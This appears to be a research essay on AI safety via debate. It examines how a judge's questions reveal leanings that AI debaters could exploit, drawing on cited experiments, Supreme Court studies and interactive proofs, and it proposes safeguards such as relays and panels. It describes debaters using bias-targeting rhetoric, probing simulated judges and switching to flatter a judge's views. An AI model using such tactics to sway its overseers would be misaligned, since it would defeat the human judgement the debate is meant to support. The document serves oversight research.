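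B might have raised that point if it had known less about the judge. But it has only a few hundred words, so it uses them on the argument most likely to win, and a point about liberty now seems unlikely to do that. The zero-sum reward doesn't correct this, because A has no reason to raise the point either. The transcript would look like a good debate, with every claim about fairness challenged and answered.

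The formula leaves out this loss, but an example shows how large it could be. Suppose that in 10% of debates, the judge would reach the full-hearing verdict only if someone raised a consideration outside the judge's stated outlook. Suppose also that debaters raise it 50% of the time when they don't know the judge's outlook and 10% of the time when they do. The judge's frankness then reduces the share of debates that reach the full-hearing verdict by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 4 percentage points, even though both debaters benefit equally from it. The gains from clarification would have to offset this loss as well.

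If debaters can choose their own answers, as the original rules allow, both could adopt the judge's view, leaving nobody to argue for the alternative. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models that read a description of a judge who disagreed with them often switched to the judge's side. The researchers asked each model separately, so the experiment doesn't show two opponents choosing the same answer.

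The judge can reduce the problem by asking what neither side has discussed. That question reveals little about the judge's values, though a debater may still answer with an omitted point that it expects this judge to like.

### Rhetorical tactics in front of an opponent

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can sway people through its style of argument while an opponent argues the other side. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The 369 participants, who had not read the story, each read one debate and chose which suspect was guilty. They received a small bonus if they were right.

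The researchers made 68 versions of the debates, four plain and 64 in which one side used a tactic aimed at a common bias: it returned to information the judge had seen early on, wrote at greater length, relied on fallacies, or used professional-sounding jargon. The tactics helped the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each had too few participants to be statistically significant alone.

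However, the opponent could not respond to the tactics, because the researchers made each new version by rewriting only one side's argument and rebuttal and keeping the other side's speeches from the plain debate. The opponent was therefore answering speeches that the participants never saw, and it could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The result shows how much a tactic gains when the opponent's case is present but nobody answers the tactic.

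The researchers also screened the manipulated debates using six language models as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to tactics that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and average attempts might do worse. A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, but Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use these tactics and did not test whether training would produce them.

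It is unclear whether pointing out the tactics would have helped. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may have resisted the tactic because they noticed it. But participants answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side's case may be more willing to call that side manipulative.

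The participants were also not very good at finding the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not it was honest. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some of this may reflect differences between the stories. Still, it suggests that two debaters with the same information can have unequal chances of winning for reasons unrelated to the truth.

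The debaters in this experiment did not probe the judges, who said nothing to them, and the tactics were the same for every judge. A debater can therefore exploit widely shared biases without learning anything about its judge. Liu and colleagues expect personalisation to create further opportunities for manipulation, which is plausible, but the small gains from tailoring in the British persuasion experiments are a reason for caution. To test properly whether the opposing debater cancels the advantage, researchers could let it rewrite its replies after reading the manipulated speeches.

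### Debaters who don't know the judge's beliefs

Carro and colleagues found more encouraging results with human judges. They wrote claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing, about which many people have vague and often mistaken ideas. Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific claims, read a three-round debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

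Among 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Those who began with the mistaken general belief improved more, from 20% to 44%, while those with the correct belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither group was large enough for its own gain to be statistically significant.

Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Their accuracy fell even though they could question the consultant, whereas the judges of the debates could not speak. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, which could be chance in samples of this size. The lopsided changes of mind in the debates are therefore stronger evidence than the difference in final accuracy.

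The researchers generated the debates beforehand and did not tell the debaters what the judges believed, so the debaters could not adapt to them. The study therefore shows that debate can correct mistaken judges when q is ½, but not whether it would still do so if the debaters knew what the judges believed. The researchers also chose unfamiliar topics, so the judges probably held their beliefs less firmly than people hold moral or political ones.

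The same materials would make a good test of the formula. Researchers could show a judge's first answer and confidence to both debaters, only the honest one, only the dishonest one, or neither. Because the judge would still be silent, b would be zero. Comparing each one-sided condition with the condition in which neither debater sees this information would show how much the informed debater gains, and the condition in which both see it would show whether the gains cancel.

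The AI judges behaved differently. Carro and colleagues wrote a correct or mistaken general belief into each judge's instructions. In the experiments with panels, before the judges conferred, debate moved them further towards the belief they had been given. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with the correct belief. Among those with the mistaken belief, it fell from 10.9% to 3.9%, even though every debate included an honest debater.

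The debaters didn't know the judges' beliefs, so probing or tailoring can't explain this. The judges may have noticed mainly the arguments that suited them. They may also have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Results for single AI judges were mixed. Among those with mistaken beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

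The judges already chose the dishonest debater's answer 96% of the time, so learning their beliefs could hardly have helped that debater. It could have helped the honest debater a great deal, if that debater also had an argument that would change those beliefs. With judges like these, hiding their beliefs from the debaters could leave a mistake uncorrected.

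## What do courts show about questions that reveal a judge's leaning?

US Supreme Court justices question the lawyers on both sides before voting, so researchers can compare the questions with the votes. The petitioner, the party that lost in a lower court, argues first and asks the nine justices to reverse the decision. The respondent then defends it. Each side usually has half an hour. The justices already have written arguments from both sides, and they interrupt often. They vote in private afterwards, and the majority decides.

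### Predicting the winner from the questions

Before John Roberts became Chief Justice, he counted the questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. Johnson, Black and colleagues tested his observation in *Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (2009), using 2,086 cases from the 1979 to 1995 terms. When the justices asked both sides the same number of questions, the petitioner had a 64% chance of winning. That chance fell to 39% when they asked the petitioner 50 more questions than the other side, and to 18% at the largest gap, 94 questions.

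The model behind these figures also included the court's ideology, the federal government's support for either side, and briefs from outside groups. It correctly predicted the winner in 66.2% of cases, or 67.5% when the researchers counted the justices' words instead of their questions. Always predicting a win for the petitioner would have been right about 60% of the time, so the improvement is modest, and the questions account for only part of it.

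*Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2010) extended the data to 2,952 cases. Petitioners won 62% of all the cases, 71% of those in which they got fewer questions than the respondent, and 53% of those in which they got more. Knowing only which side got more questions therefore changes the odds that the petitioner wins by a factor of about 1.5. In the invented car-ban example, the judge's follow-up to A's concession changed the odds by a factor of 3.5.

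Roberts's rule does poorly on these larger numbers. Predicting a win for the side that got fewer questions would be right about 59% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting a win for the petitioner. The question count is predictive mostly when the imbalance is large.

Large imbalances are also more typical of one-sided cases. Epstein and colleagues compared the average number of questions to each side with the closeness of the vote:

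| Vote | Petitioner won: questions to petitioner / respondent | Respondent won: questions to petitioner / respondent |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 57.5 / 57.5 | 60.8 / 59.8 |
| 7–2 | 58.6 / 63.7 | 63.2 / 54.3 |
| 9–0 | 51.4 / 59.0 | 59.0 / 49.1 |

In the closest cases, where better advocacy could most easily change the result, the total number of questions each side gets reveals almost nothing about the court's leaning. This is probably because justices on opposite sides question opposite lawyers, so the totals even out.

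The questions of individual justices can still be informative. In the 2004 to 2007 terms, when Roberts went on to vote for the respondent, he had asked petitioners an average of 5.5 more questions than respondents. But the number of questions Anthony Kennedy asked each side did not predict his vote. Lawyers had the most reason to want to predict Kennedy's vote, because he was the swing justice and often decided close cases. He is only one judge, but it would make sense if undecided people question both sides about equally.

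A judge's wording and tone can also reveal a leaning. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson, 2023) gives the example of a question that begins "but, counsel, you can't tell me", which reveals doubt before the justice has finished asking it. It also cites research that found a justice's voice tends to rise in pitch with emotion. In recordings of 1,773 cases from 1982 to 2014, justices were less likely to vote for a side if they had addressed it in a higher voice. Pitch alone predicted 57.5% of individual votes and 66.6% of case outcomes. Speakers have little control over their pitch, so it could reveal a leaning that a judge is trying to hide. Pitch can't reveal anything when the judge types questions, as in the AI debates described earlier.

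All these predictions use the complete argument. A lawyer who wants to adapt has to do so after hearing a few questions, when the evidence is much weaker.

### Questions meant for other justices

Epstein and colleagues, one of whom was a federal appeals judge, discuss two reasons why justices might ask the losing side more questions. The justices may doubt that side after reading the briefs and want to test its case, asking again whenever an answer doesn't satisfy them. Or they may have largely made up their minds and be using questions to persuade their colleagues, by exposing weaknesses in the case and leaving that side's lawyer less time to make better points.

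Justices have good reason to use their questions during oral argument to influence colleagues, because they usually deliberate only briefly afterwards. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) adds that a judge who has cast even a tentative vote may fear losing face by changing it, so a colleague who wants to influence that vote should act early. William Rehnquist, a former Chief Justice whom Johnson and colleagues quote, wrote that justices' questions to a lawyer "may in fact be for the benefit of their colleagues".

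In *Yates v. United States*, a case about undersized fish thrown overboard, the justices had to decide whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a law on destroying evidence. Dickinson recounts that Roberts asked the government's lawyer what people in the street would say if asked whether a fish was a record, document or tangible object. Roberts may have wanted to know how the government would answer an obvious objection, in which case a good answer might have won his vote. He may also have been using the question to argue with a colleague, in which case the lawyer had more to gain by working out which colleague and answering for that person's benefit.

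The voting data fit both explanations. Kennedy, for example, tended to vote against the side that the other justices questioned more. Their questions may have persuaded him, or he may have seen the same weakness in that side's argument as they did.

A single judge in an AI debate has no colleagues to persuade, so their questions should be a better guide to their own doubts than those of a judge on a panel. A judge who is nearly persuaded can still ask a hard question, but in the Supreme Court, a side that is questioned heavily is on average more likely to lose.

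### Do lawyers adapt, and does it win votes?

There is some evidence that lawyers speak differently to justices who oppose them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, analysed 50,389 exchanges from 204 Supreme Court cases. They looked at eight kinds of small words that people choose mostly without thinking, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. For each kind of word, m, they measured how far a speaker echoes the previous one:

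C = P(reply contains m | previous remark contains m) − P(reply contains m)

For instance, if a lawyer uses a preposition in 60% of replies to a group of justices, but in 66% of replies when the justice has just used one, C is 6 percentage points. Lawyers echoed justices who later voted against them more than those who later voted for them. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues explain this by dependence, since a lawyer has more to gain from changing the mind of a justice who disagrees.

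But the lawyers may not have learned from the questions which justices disagreed with them. They study the justices beforehand and often know roughly how each one leans. They also changed their style, probably without noticing, which is different from choosing another argument. We can't tell whether echoing works, because the comparison sorts the justices by their final votes, so a hostile justice won over by echoing would count as friendly.

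Oral argument may well influence votes. Rehnquist said he left the bench feeling differently about a "significant minority" of cases, though he seldom reversed his view completely. Johnson and colleagues describe earlier research on Justice Harry Blackmun's private grades of lawyers' arguments. Lawyers with higher grades won more of the justices' votes, even after the researchers allowed for ideology. This suggests that good advocacy helps, although a strong case may also be easier to argue well. The grades don't distinguish lawyers who inferred the justices' views and changed course from those who had good answers ready.

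None of these studies shows a lawyer winning a vote by changing course in response to a justice's question. Researchers could look for this among respondents' lawyers, who hear everything the justices ask the petitioner before speaking. They could compare the lawyer's opening with the written brief to see whether it moves towards the justices' apparent concerns, and then test whether lawyers who move further win more votes than the briefs and the justices' records would predict.

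### Written questions from jurors

Some American trial courts also let jurors question witnesses, usually through the judge. A juror writes the question down, and the judge discusses it with both sides' lawyers out of the jury's hearing. A judge who allows the question reads it to the witness in a neutral voice, sometimes after rewording it.

This removes the juror's tone of voice and any loaded wording before the witness and the other jurors hear the question. It does much less to hide the juror's leaning from the lawyers, who read the original question while they discuss whether to allow it, and so see even the questions the judge refuses to ask. If a juror in a road-accident trial asks whether the driver had been drinking, and the judge rules the question out, the witness never hears it. But both lawyers learn that at least one juror suspects the driver had been drinking, and they can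 prepare their closing speeches accordingly.

The procedure mainly keeps improper questions out of the trial. To hide a judge's leaning in an AI debate, whoever relays the judge's questions would have to keep the original versions from the debaters.

### Practising on a simulated judge

Lawyers can also rehearse for the questions a judge might ask. *Facts & Fictions*, by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, recounts how the Supreme Court lawyer Neal Katyal used an AI system trained on 25 years of justices' questions to prepare for a 2025 tariff case. He later said in a talk that it had predicted the broad outline of the argument he faced.

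In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems can produce what a justice would say next in an argument. They took 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024 and gave models the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who would speak next. Some versions received a description of the justice's philosophy and politics, and others could search the case files and look up past votes.

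Many of the simulated remarks sounded convincing. When people compared pairs of remarks and chose the more realistic one, the best simulator, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6%, and the justices' real remarks scored 41.1%. The real remarks may have scored lower partly because they include procedural comments, which can look dull next to a pointed legal question.

Whether the simulator raises the right issues matters more to a lawyer. The researchers generated questions for all nine justices, three times each, in response to a lawyer's opening statement. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues that came up in the real argument. The best one covered every part of an issue only 41% of the time. With 27 attempts, some questions would probably hit the main issues by luck, and the measure doesn't penalise questions about issues that never arose.

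This test also can't show whether a simulator knows what concerns a particular justice, because it combines the questions for all nine justices. Some models did vary their tone plausibly, with GPT-4o asking more neutral questions as Roberts than as Samuel Alito. But adding a description of the justice didn't noticeably change how combative the questions were. To tailor its argument, a debater would need to predict what a particular judge cares about, which is harder than predicting what a case is about.

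The simulated justices were also too agreeable. When the researchers rewrote some of the lawyers' answers so that the lawyer suddenly conceded and argued for the other side, the simulated justices challenged the switch less than 10% of the time. A debater that practised on such a judge could learn to make moves that a real judge would reject at once.

Newer models may simulate judges better than the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With an accurate enough simulator, a debater could probe the judge's views before the debate begins. It could try an appeal to fairness and an appeal to liberty on the simulated judge, then use only the more successful one in the real debate, where its opponent would see no probing to object to. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether practising with their simulators improves real lawyers' arguments or wins them votes.

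### Differences between courts and AI debates

Supreme Court justices have long public voting records, so lawyers learn less from their questions than from an unfamiliar judge's. In divided cases, Epstein and colleagues found that conservative justices were on average 52 percentage points more likely to vote for a petitioner who was appealing a liberal decision than for one appealing a conservative decision. Liberal justices showed a 41-point difference in the other direction. Clarence Thomas hardly ever asked a question in the 2004 to 2007 terms, but his votes followed this pattern more closely than any other justice's, so his silence would not have hidden his leaning. In an AI debate with an unfamiliar judge, a question may be the debater's only evidence of the judge's leaning.

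Lawyers also get little practice with the same judges. In the cases that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied, 73% of the lawyers appeared only once and nobody appeared more than 15 times, whereas developers could train a debater on many thousands of debates and reward it for each win. The lawyers who appear most often, such as those representing the federal government, also have a reason for restraint because they need to protect their reputation with the justices. A debater doesn't have that reason if it never faces the same judge again.

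A Supreme Court lawyer also needs five votes, and an appeal designed for one justice may put off another. A debater with one judge can commit to the framing that judge prefers. Lawyers also file their main arguments in writing beforehand, so a justice can compare what they say in court with their brief. An AI debater writes each speech after hearing from the judge, so nobody has a record of the case it would have made without hearing from the judge.

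## Which limits on contact keep the benefits of interaction?

In theory, a judge can question a debater closely without revealing any opinion. The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may be lying. The verifier rarely accepts a false claim, because it makes random choices that keep the prover from preparing for its questions.

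Suppose a prover claims that two networks of six stations are different, meaning that renaming the stations can't turn one into the other. The verifier can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle the names of its stations and ask the prover which network it started from. If the networks are different, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and is wrong half the time. The verifier must keep its pick secret, because a prover that knew it would always pass.

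Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any proof in which the verifier hides its random choices has an equivalent, with two extra rounds, in which the prover sees them all.

The public version of the network test relies on counting. If neither network has any symmetry, each has 720 versions with the names rearranged. Together they have 1,440 versions if they are different and 720 if they are the same. The verifier openly picks a random rule that gives every possible network a number from 1 to 4,096, and then a random target number. The prover has to find a version with that number and show how to get it from one of the original networks. Such a version exists at most 18% of the time if there are 720 versions, and at least 28% of the time if there are 1,440. If the verifier repeats the test often enough, it can tell from the prover's success rate whether the networks differ,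 even though the prover knows everything the verifier knows.

In a public-coin interactive proof, the verifier sends only random messages, which reveal no opinion. The judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate result asks no questions. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier questioning a single prover can decide any problem in PSPACE, the same class that the silent judge can decide by listening to two debaters. In theory, then, an opposing debater can replace the verifier's questions.

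Neither result settles the question for human judges. A verifier's rule for accepting answers is fixed before it starts, and its method ensures that a false claim will fail a good share of random tests. Human judges often ask questions because they are confused. A judge who has misread a quotation needs to ask about that quotation, which a random question would probably miss. Human judges may also be biased, and a debater who knows about a bias can exploit it even if the judge says nothing.

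*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses how to fit people into this theory. It describes a huge hypothetical computation with human judgements at the ends of its branches. Running all of it would be impractical, so a method like debate has to skip most of the steps. The post identifies systematic human error as a weak point, because debate can at best reach the answer that the full computation would have given, and that answer can be wrong if people make the same mistake on every branch.

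### Seven possible limits

A human judge therefore has to choose between useful questions and uninformative ones, or find a way to limit what the useful ones reveal.

| Limit | What it hides from the debaters | What it costs | What they can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide credences but allow questions | Which way the judge leans, and how far | Debaters may go on arguing about settled points | The values behind the questions |
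| Allow only factual or clarifying questions | Direct statements of values | Guidance on which values matter to the judge | Which facts the judge thinks could decide the case |
| Fix the questions in advance | The judge's reactions to the debate | Correction of misreadings, and follow-up questions | The judge's concerns, if the judge wrote the list |
| Have a neutral relay reword the questions | Wording, tone and stray comments | Some precision | The topic of each question |
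| Hold questions until both sides have submitted their main arguments | Everything, while they write those arguments | The chance to redirect the debate early | Everything, in time for the last speeches |
| Let one person ask and another decide | The decider's leaning | Answers to the decider's own questions | Any views the two people share |
| Use a panel of judges | Nothing, but each judge's leaning matters less | More judges' time | Views that most of the panel share |

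Michael et al. and Khan et al. let judges ask whatever they liked between rounds, so their results don't show what would happen if the rules restricted the content, wording or timing of questions. The case for most of these limits relies on reasoning and on evidence from related settings.

### Hiding the credence

Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's new credence on every turn, while Khan and colleagues asked judges for a credence only with the verdict. Comparing their results can't isolate the effect of showing credences, because the studies differed in too many other ways and neither team tried the same debates with the credence shown and hidden.

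The rule probably preserves most of the benefits of interaction. Debaters need to know when they have satisfied the judge on a point, but a judge who can ask questions can also tell them to move on without giving a number.

Hiding the judge's credences from the debaters may not protect the judge much either. In the car-ban example, a question from the judge identified the judge's values 80% of the time, and the credences from two rounds made debater A about 66% confident that the judge cared most about fairness. If a question also points to fairness, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, A should be 89% confident. Without the credences, A would still be 80% confident. Hiding them would help more if the judge's questions were uninformative, or if the debaters were using the credences to measure which of their arguments had worked.

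Developers could also undo the rule by accident. If they hide the judge's credences during a debate but use them afterwards to reward each speech, training will still teach debaters what tends to move judges, though not which way the current judge leans.

### Restricting the questions

A rule that allows only factual questions would stop a judge from asking whether fairness matters more than liberty. But the judge could still ask how many night-shift cleaners drive into the city centre, and a debater could easily guess that the judge cares about fairness to those workers. Clarifying questions reveal less about the judge's views. If a judge asks whether a pollution figure covers weekends, the debaters learn that the judge is considering the figure, but not necessarily what the judge thinks of it.

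The rule suits debates about facts, where judges mostly ask factual questions anyway. It suits the medicine case much less, because no factual question could have replaced the judge's question about past contributions.

Keeping a judge's attention on facts might also improve the verdict directly, but it may not protect the judge from manipulation. In their experiment with detective stories, Liu and colleagues grouped participants by the main reason they gave for their verdict. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to find the culprit more often, but no type of reasoning protected people from the biased rhetoric. This is weak evidence about what a rule would do, because some groups were small, the stories differed in difficulty, and participants chose how to reason.

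Fixing the questions in advance would stop debaters from learning how the judge reacts to their arguments. But if the judge writes the questions and the debaters see them at the start, the debaters learn the judge's concerns before the first speech, when that information is most useful.

The judge could instead draw from a public list of questions at random, such as "What is the strongest evidence against your position?" or "Who would be worse off if you are right?" Because the draw doesn't depend on the judge, it reveals nothing about them, as in the public version of an interactive proof. These questions might bring out points that both debaters would prefer to avoid. In the spy debate, debater A would not have learned from them that the judge had overlooked the line about small arms.

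### Passing questions through a relay

A relay, probably another AI system, could rewrite each question before the debaters see it. It would turn "Is it fair to put this woman at the back of the queue?" into "How should past contributions affect priority?" This would hide the judge's sympathy for the woman but still reveal an interest in past contributions. The relay could also put every question to both debaters, so that neither could tell whose case the judge doubted.

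Neither the debaters nor any system that trains them should ever see the judge's original questions, unlike the lawyers in American trials where jurors submit questions.

Rewording the judge's questions can't hide their topic, but the relay could disguise it by mixing in questions the judge didn't ask. One way is to replace half of the judge's questions with ones that a randomly chosen judge might have asked. The debaters then learn half as much about the judge's values, but the judge also gets only half as many answers. The benefit of clarification and the harm from disclosure both halve in the break-even formula, so if questions did more harm than good before, they still do, but the net harm is half as large.

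If the relay adds questions instead of replacing them, the judge still gets an answer to every question they asked. For example, when a judge who cares about fairness asks about poor households, the relay could also ask about drivers' freedom. If the debaters can't tell which question is the judge's, q falls to 0.5 and A gains nothing by tailoring its case. The extra question also makes the debaters discuss a consideration that they might both have left out to please this judge.

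The drawback is that two 60-word answers would leave only 30 words of a 150-word speech for everything else. Developers could raise the limit, but they would then have to watch for judges who favour longer speeches. The relay would also need to invent convincing questions, because a debater could learn to recognise poor imitations.

### Asking later

Another possibility is to make both debaters submit their main arguments before the judge says anything. This would leave a record of the case each debater made without knowing the judge's reaction, much like the written brief in a Supreme Court case. The judge and the opponent could then see if a debater later abandoned a strong argument or contradicted itself.

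The three-round example shows how much the delay might help. In it, a matching framing adds 10 percentage points per speech, so each speech A writes after hearing an informative question brings an extra 0.1(q − ½), or 3 percentage points when q is 0.8.

| When the judge asks the question | A's chance of winning | Gain over a silent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first speech | 54% | 9 points |
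| After the first speech | 51% | 6 points |
| After the second speech | 48% | 3 points |
| Never | 45% | 0 points |

The benefits of questions may not shrink as quickly. A debater needs only one speech to correct a misreading, so a judge who waits until just before the last round could still get most corrections. Waiting is worse when the judge wants to redirect the debate, because by then the debaters may have spent two speeches on something the judge already accepts. Waiting also makes it easier for debaters to evade questions. The judge in the spy debate had to ask debater B twice for the same passage, so judges would probably need at least one follow-up question.

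The rules would also have to specify whether the last speeches can include new material. Allowing it could let a debater hold back its best arguments until it knows what the judge wants to hear, but banning it might leave an honest debater unable to answer the judge. In the spy debate, Debater A produced its winning quotation only after the judge's hint. A compromise would be to allow new evidence that directly answers a question, but no new main arguments.

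### One person asks, another decides

One person could question the debaters, and another could read the debate afterwards, with the questioner's remarks removed, and give the verdict. The debaters could still learn the questioner's leaning, but that would help them only as far as they could infer the second person's leaning from it.

Suppose the decider has the same values as the questioner with probability s. If a question identifies the questioner's values with probability q, it identifies the decider's with probability:

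qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

With q at 0.8, this is 50% if the two people's values are unrelated (s = 0.5), 62% if s is 0.7, and 74% if s is 0.9. The separation therefore works best if the questioner and the decider come from groups with different outlooks. Separating two people from the same university debating team might give very little protection.

Removing the remarks also protects the decider from the questioner's opinions, which is why Khan and colleagues deleted judges' last comments before training an AI judge. In a related test, they deleted all the judge's comments and gave GPT-4-Turbo two to four of the edited debates as worked examples, which raised its accuracy as a judge by about 6 percentage points. The debates were therefore still useful without the comments, though the team did not compare them with unedited versions.

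Deleting the judge's remarks isn't quite enough, since a debater who writes "You asked whether this is fair to older patients" reveals the question. The debaters would have to write answers that make sense without the question, or an editor would have to remove such references without changing the argument.

The main drawback of separating the questioner from the decider is that the decider may be confused about something the questioner understood. That may be one reason AI judges did worse in the interactive debates that Khan and colleagues ran, where GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions. But accuracy also fell when GPT-4-Turbo itself gave the verdict, so the separation can't be the whole explanation. The remarks also stayed in those transcripts.

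The same study also tested human deciders, though only in consultancy. In one version, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and a person read the exchange and decided. In the other, the person both questioned the consultant and decided. The researchers found no significant difference. This mildly supports the idea that someone other than the decider can ask the questions, but the consultant had no opponent, and the study was too small to rule out a difference of several points.

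### Panels

A panel of judges can make each judge's leaning less useful to a debater, because an appeal that wins one vote may lose another. It doesn't hide those leanings.

In the car-ban example, A wins a judge's vote 60% of the time with a matching framing and 30% otherwise. Suppose three judges hear the same debate and the majority decides. A has to use one framing for all of them, so if it knows their values, it picks the framing that matches most of the panel. Given the framing and the judges' values, the votes are independent.

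| Who decides | A's chance without knowing their values | A's chance if it knows their values | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 45.0% | 60.0% | 15.0 points |
| Three judges whose values are unrelated | 42.5% | 54.0% | 11.5 points |
| Three judges who all have the same values | 43.2% | 64.8% | 21.6 points |

A mixed panel reduces the value of the information by about a quarter. A uniform panel makes it more valuable than with one judge, because the right framing appeals to every member. A would also win 64.8% of the time if each member of a mixed panel held a separate debate, since it could adapt to each person. A mixed panel therefore offers protection only if its members hear the same debate.

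In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) similarly argues, about judges' mistakes more generally, that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when their members' errors are fairly unrelated, but when the members share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse. The majority of three judges is right 78% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

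Carro and colleagues formed 72 juries of three from people who had read the same debate about an unfamiliar technology, and calculated how each jury would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest of any procedure they tried with people.

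Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. In a pool that included many of the same people, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so simple voting added about 1 point and weighted voting about 4. With only 72 groups, either gain could be due to chance. Weighting might help because people seemed to have some idea of when they were right, and those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

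The members' prior beliefs also still mattered a great deal. With weighted voting, groups were right 86.1% of the time when most members began with the correct general belief about the technology, and 44.4% when most began with a mistaken one. The debate had raised the second figure from 19.4%, but a debater who learned what most of a panel believed would still have a good idea of how it would vote.

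Pooling verdicts helped more in Khan and colleagues' reading-comprehension debates, where weighting by confidence also worked best. The difference makes sense if judges of fictional stories make scattered mistakes, such as overlooking a quotation, while judges of real technologies share misconceptions. Value questions are probably more like the second case. Khan and colleagues say they don't know whether pooling corrected judges' mistakes or evened out good and bad performances by the debaters.

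Panels of AI judges are cheaper, but their errors tend to be very similar. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries made from repeated votes by one model on a test of following instructions. The correlation between the votes' errors, ρ, was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models and above 0.94 for another. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

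n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Seven votes with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent votes. Mixing models from different families helped less than the researchers would have expected if the judges were independent. This fits what Carro and colleagues found: panels of seven AI judges were not reliably more accurate than panels of three, and voting produced no significant improvement.

Panels might also discuss the case before they vote. Discussion did not improve accuracy among the human groups, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after talking for a few minutes. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. A debater that had convinced most of such a panel could therefore gain more votes from the discussion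 alone.

Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members differed. These judges ran on different models and played people with different backgrounds, so the researchers can't tell which kind of difference mattered. For now, the safest arrangement seems to be a varied panel whose members vote separately, with any discussion hidden from the debaters.

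None of these experiments tested a panel of judges who questioned debaters together. Such questioning could reveal the judges' shared biases as well as their differences. If three judges with different politics all ask about the same vivid anecdote, a debater learns that it persuades all of them. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued for fixed statements. A debater free to choose its claims could look for ones that most of the panel would get wrong.

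### An experiment to compare the limits

Researchers could measure the trade-off by running debates on value questions, such as the car ban, with different amounts of contact. Some weeks beforehand, judges would complete a survey about their opinion on each question and how they weigh considerations such as fairness and liberty. The survey would include many unrelated questions to hide its purpose from them, and the debaters would never see the answers.

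In the silent condition, the judge would say nothing before the verdict. In the full-contact condition, the judge would comment freely and state a credence after each round. In the relayed condition, both debaters would submit their main arguments first. A relay would then reword the judge's questions and mix in others from a different point of view. If this combination worked, later experiments could remove one part at a time to find which were necessary.

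The researchers would have to optimise the debaters separately for each condition. Otherwise full contact might look safe only because the debaters had never learned to exploit it. Training could start with simulated judges who hold varied values, but it should finish with real people, because the two may find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters that AI judges had rated very differently, and human judges were about equally accurate with both, which suggests such a difference.

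A fourth group of judges would have full contact with debaters trained only on silent judges. Comparing this group with the silent condition would show what judges gain by speaking to debaters who haven't learned to exploit what judges say. Comparing it with the ordinary full-contact condition would show what changes once debaters have learned to do so.

Since these questions have no correct answers, the researchers would compare each verdict with the same judge's verdict after a full hearing. The hearing would take place a week or two after the debate and use the best arguments from all the conditions. Because some judges would stick to their first verdict out of habit, another group with similar survey answers could go straight to the full hearing. The researchers should also include some factual questions on which people hold firm beliefs, to check that the results agree where accuracy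 can be measured.

They would also need to measure how much the judge gave away. A third model, which takes no part in the debate, could read the question and the judge's remarks but none of the debaters' speeches, and estimate the probability of each verdict. Disclosure, D, is how much the remarks improve its prediction:

D = average of [log₂ P(verdict | question and remarks) − log₂ P(verdict | question)]

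P is the probability the model assigned to the judge's actual verdict. D is zero when the judge is silent. If verdicts are evenly split, the model predicts 80% of them correctly from the judge's remarks, and its probabilities are well calibrated, D is 0.28 bits. At 65%, D is 0.07 bits. In the relayed condition, the researchers could calculate D from the judge's original questions and again from what the debaters saw. The difference would measure how much the relay had hidden.

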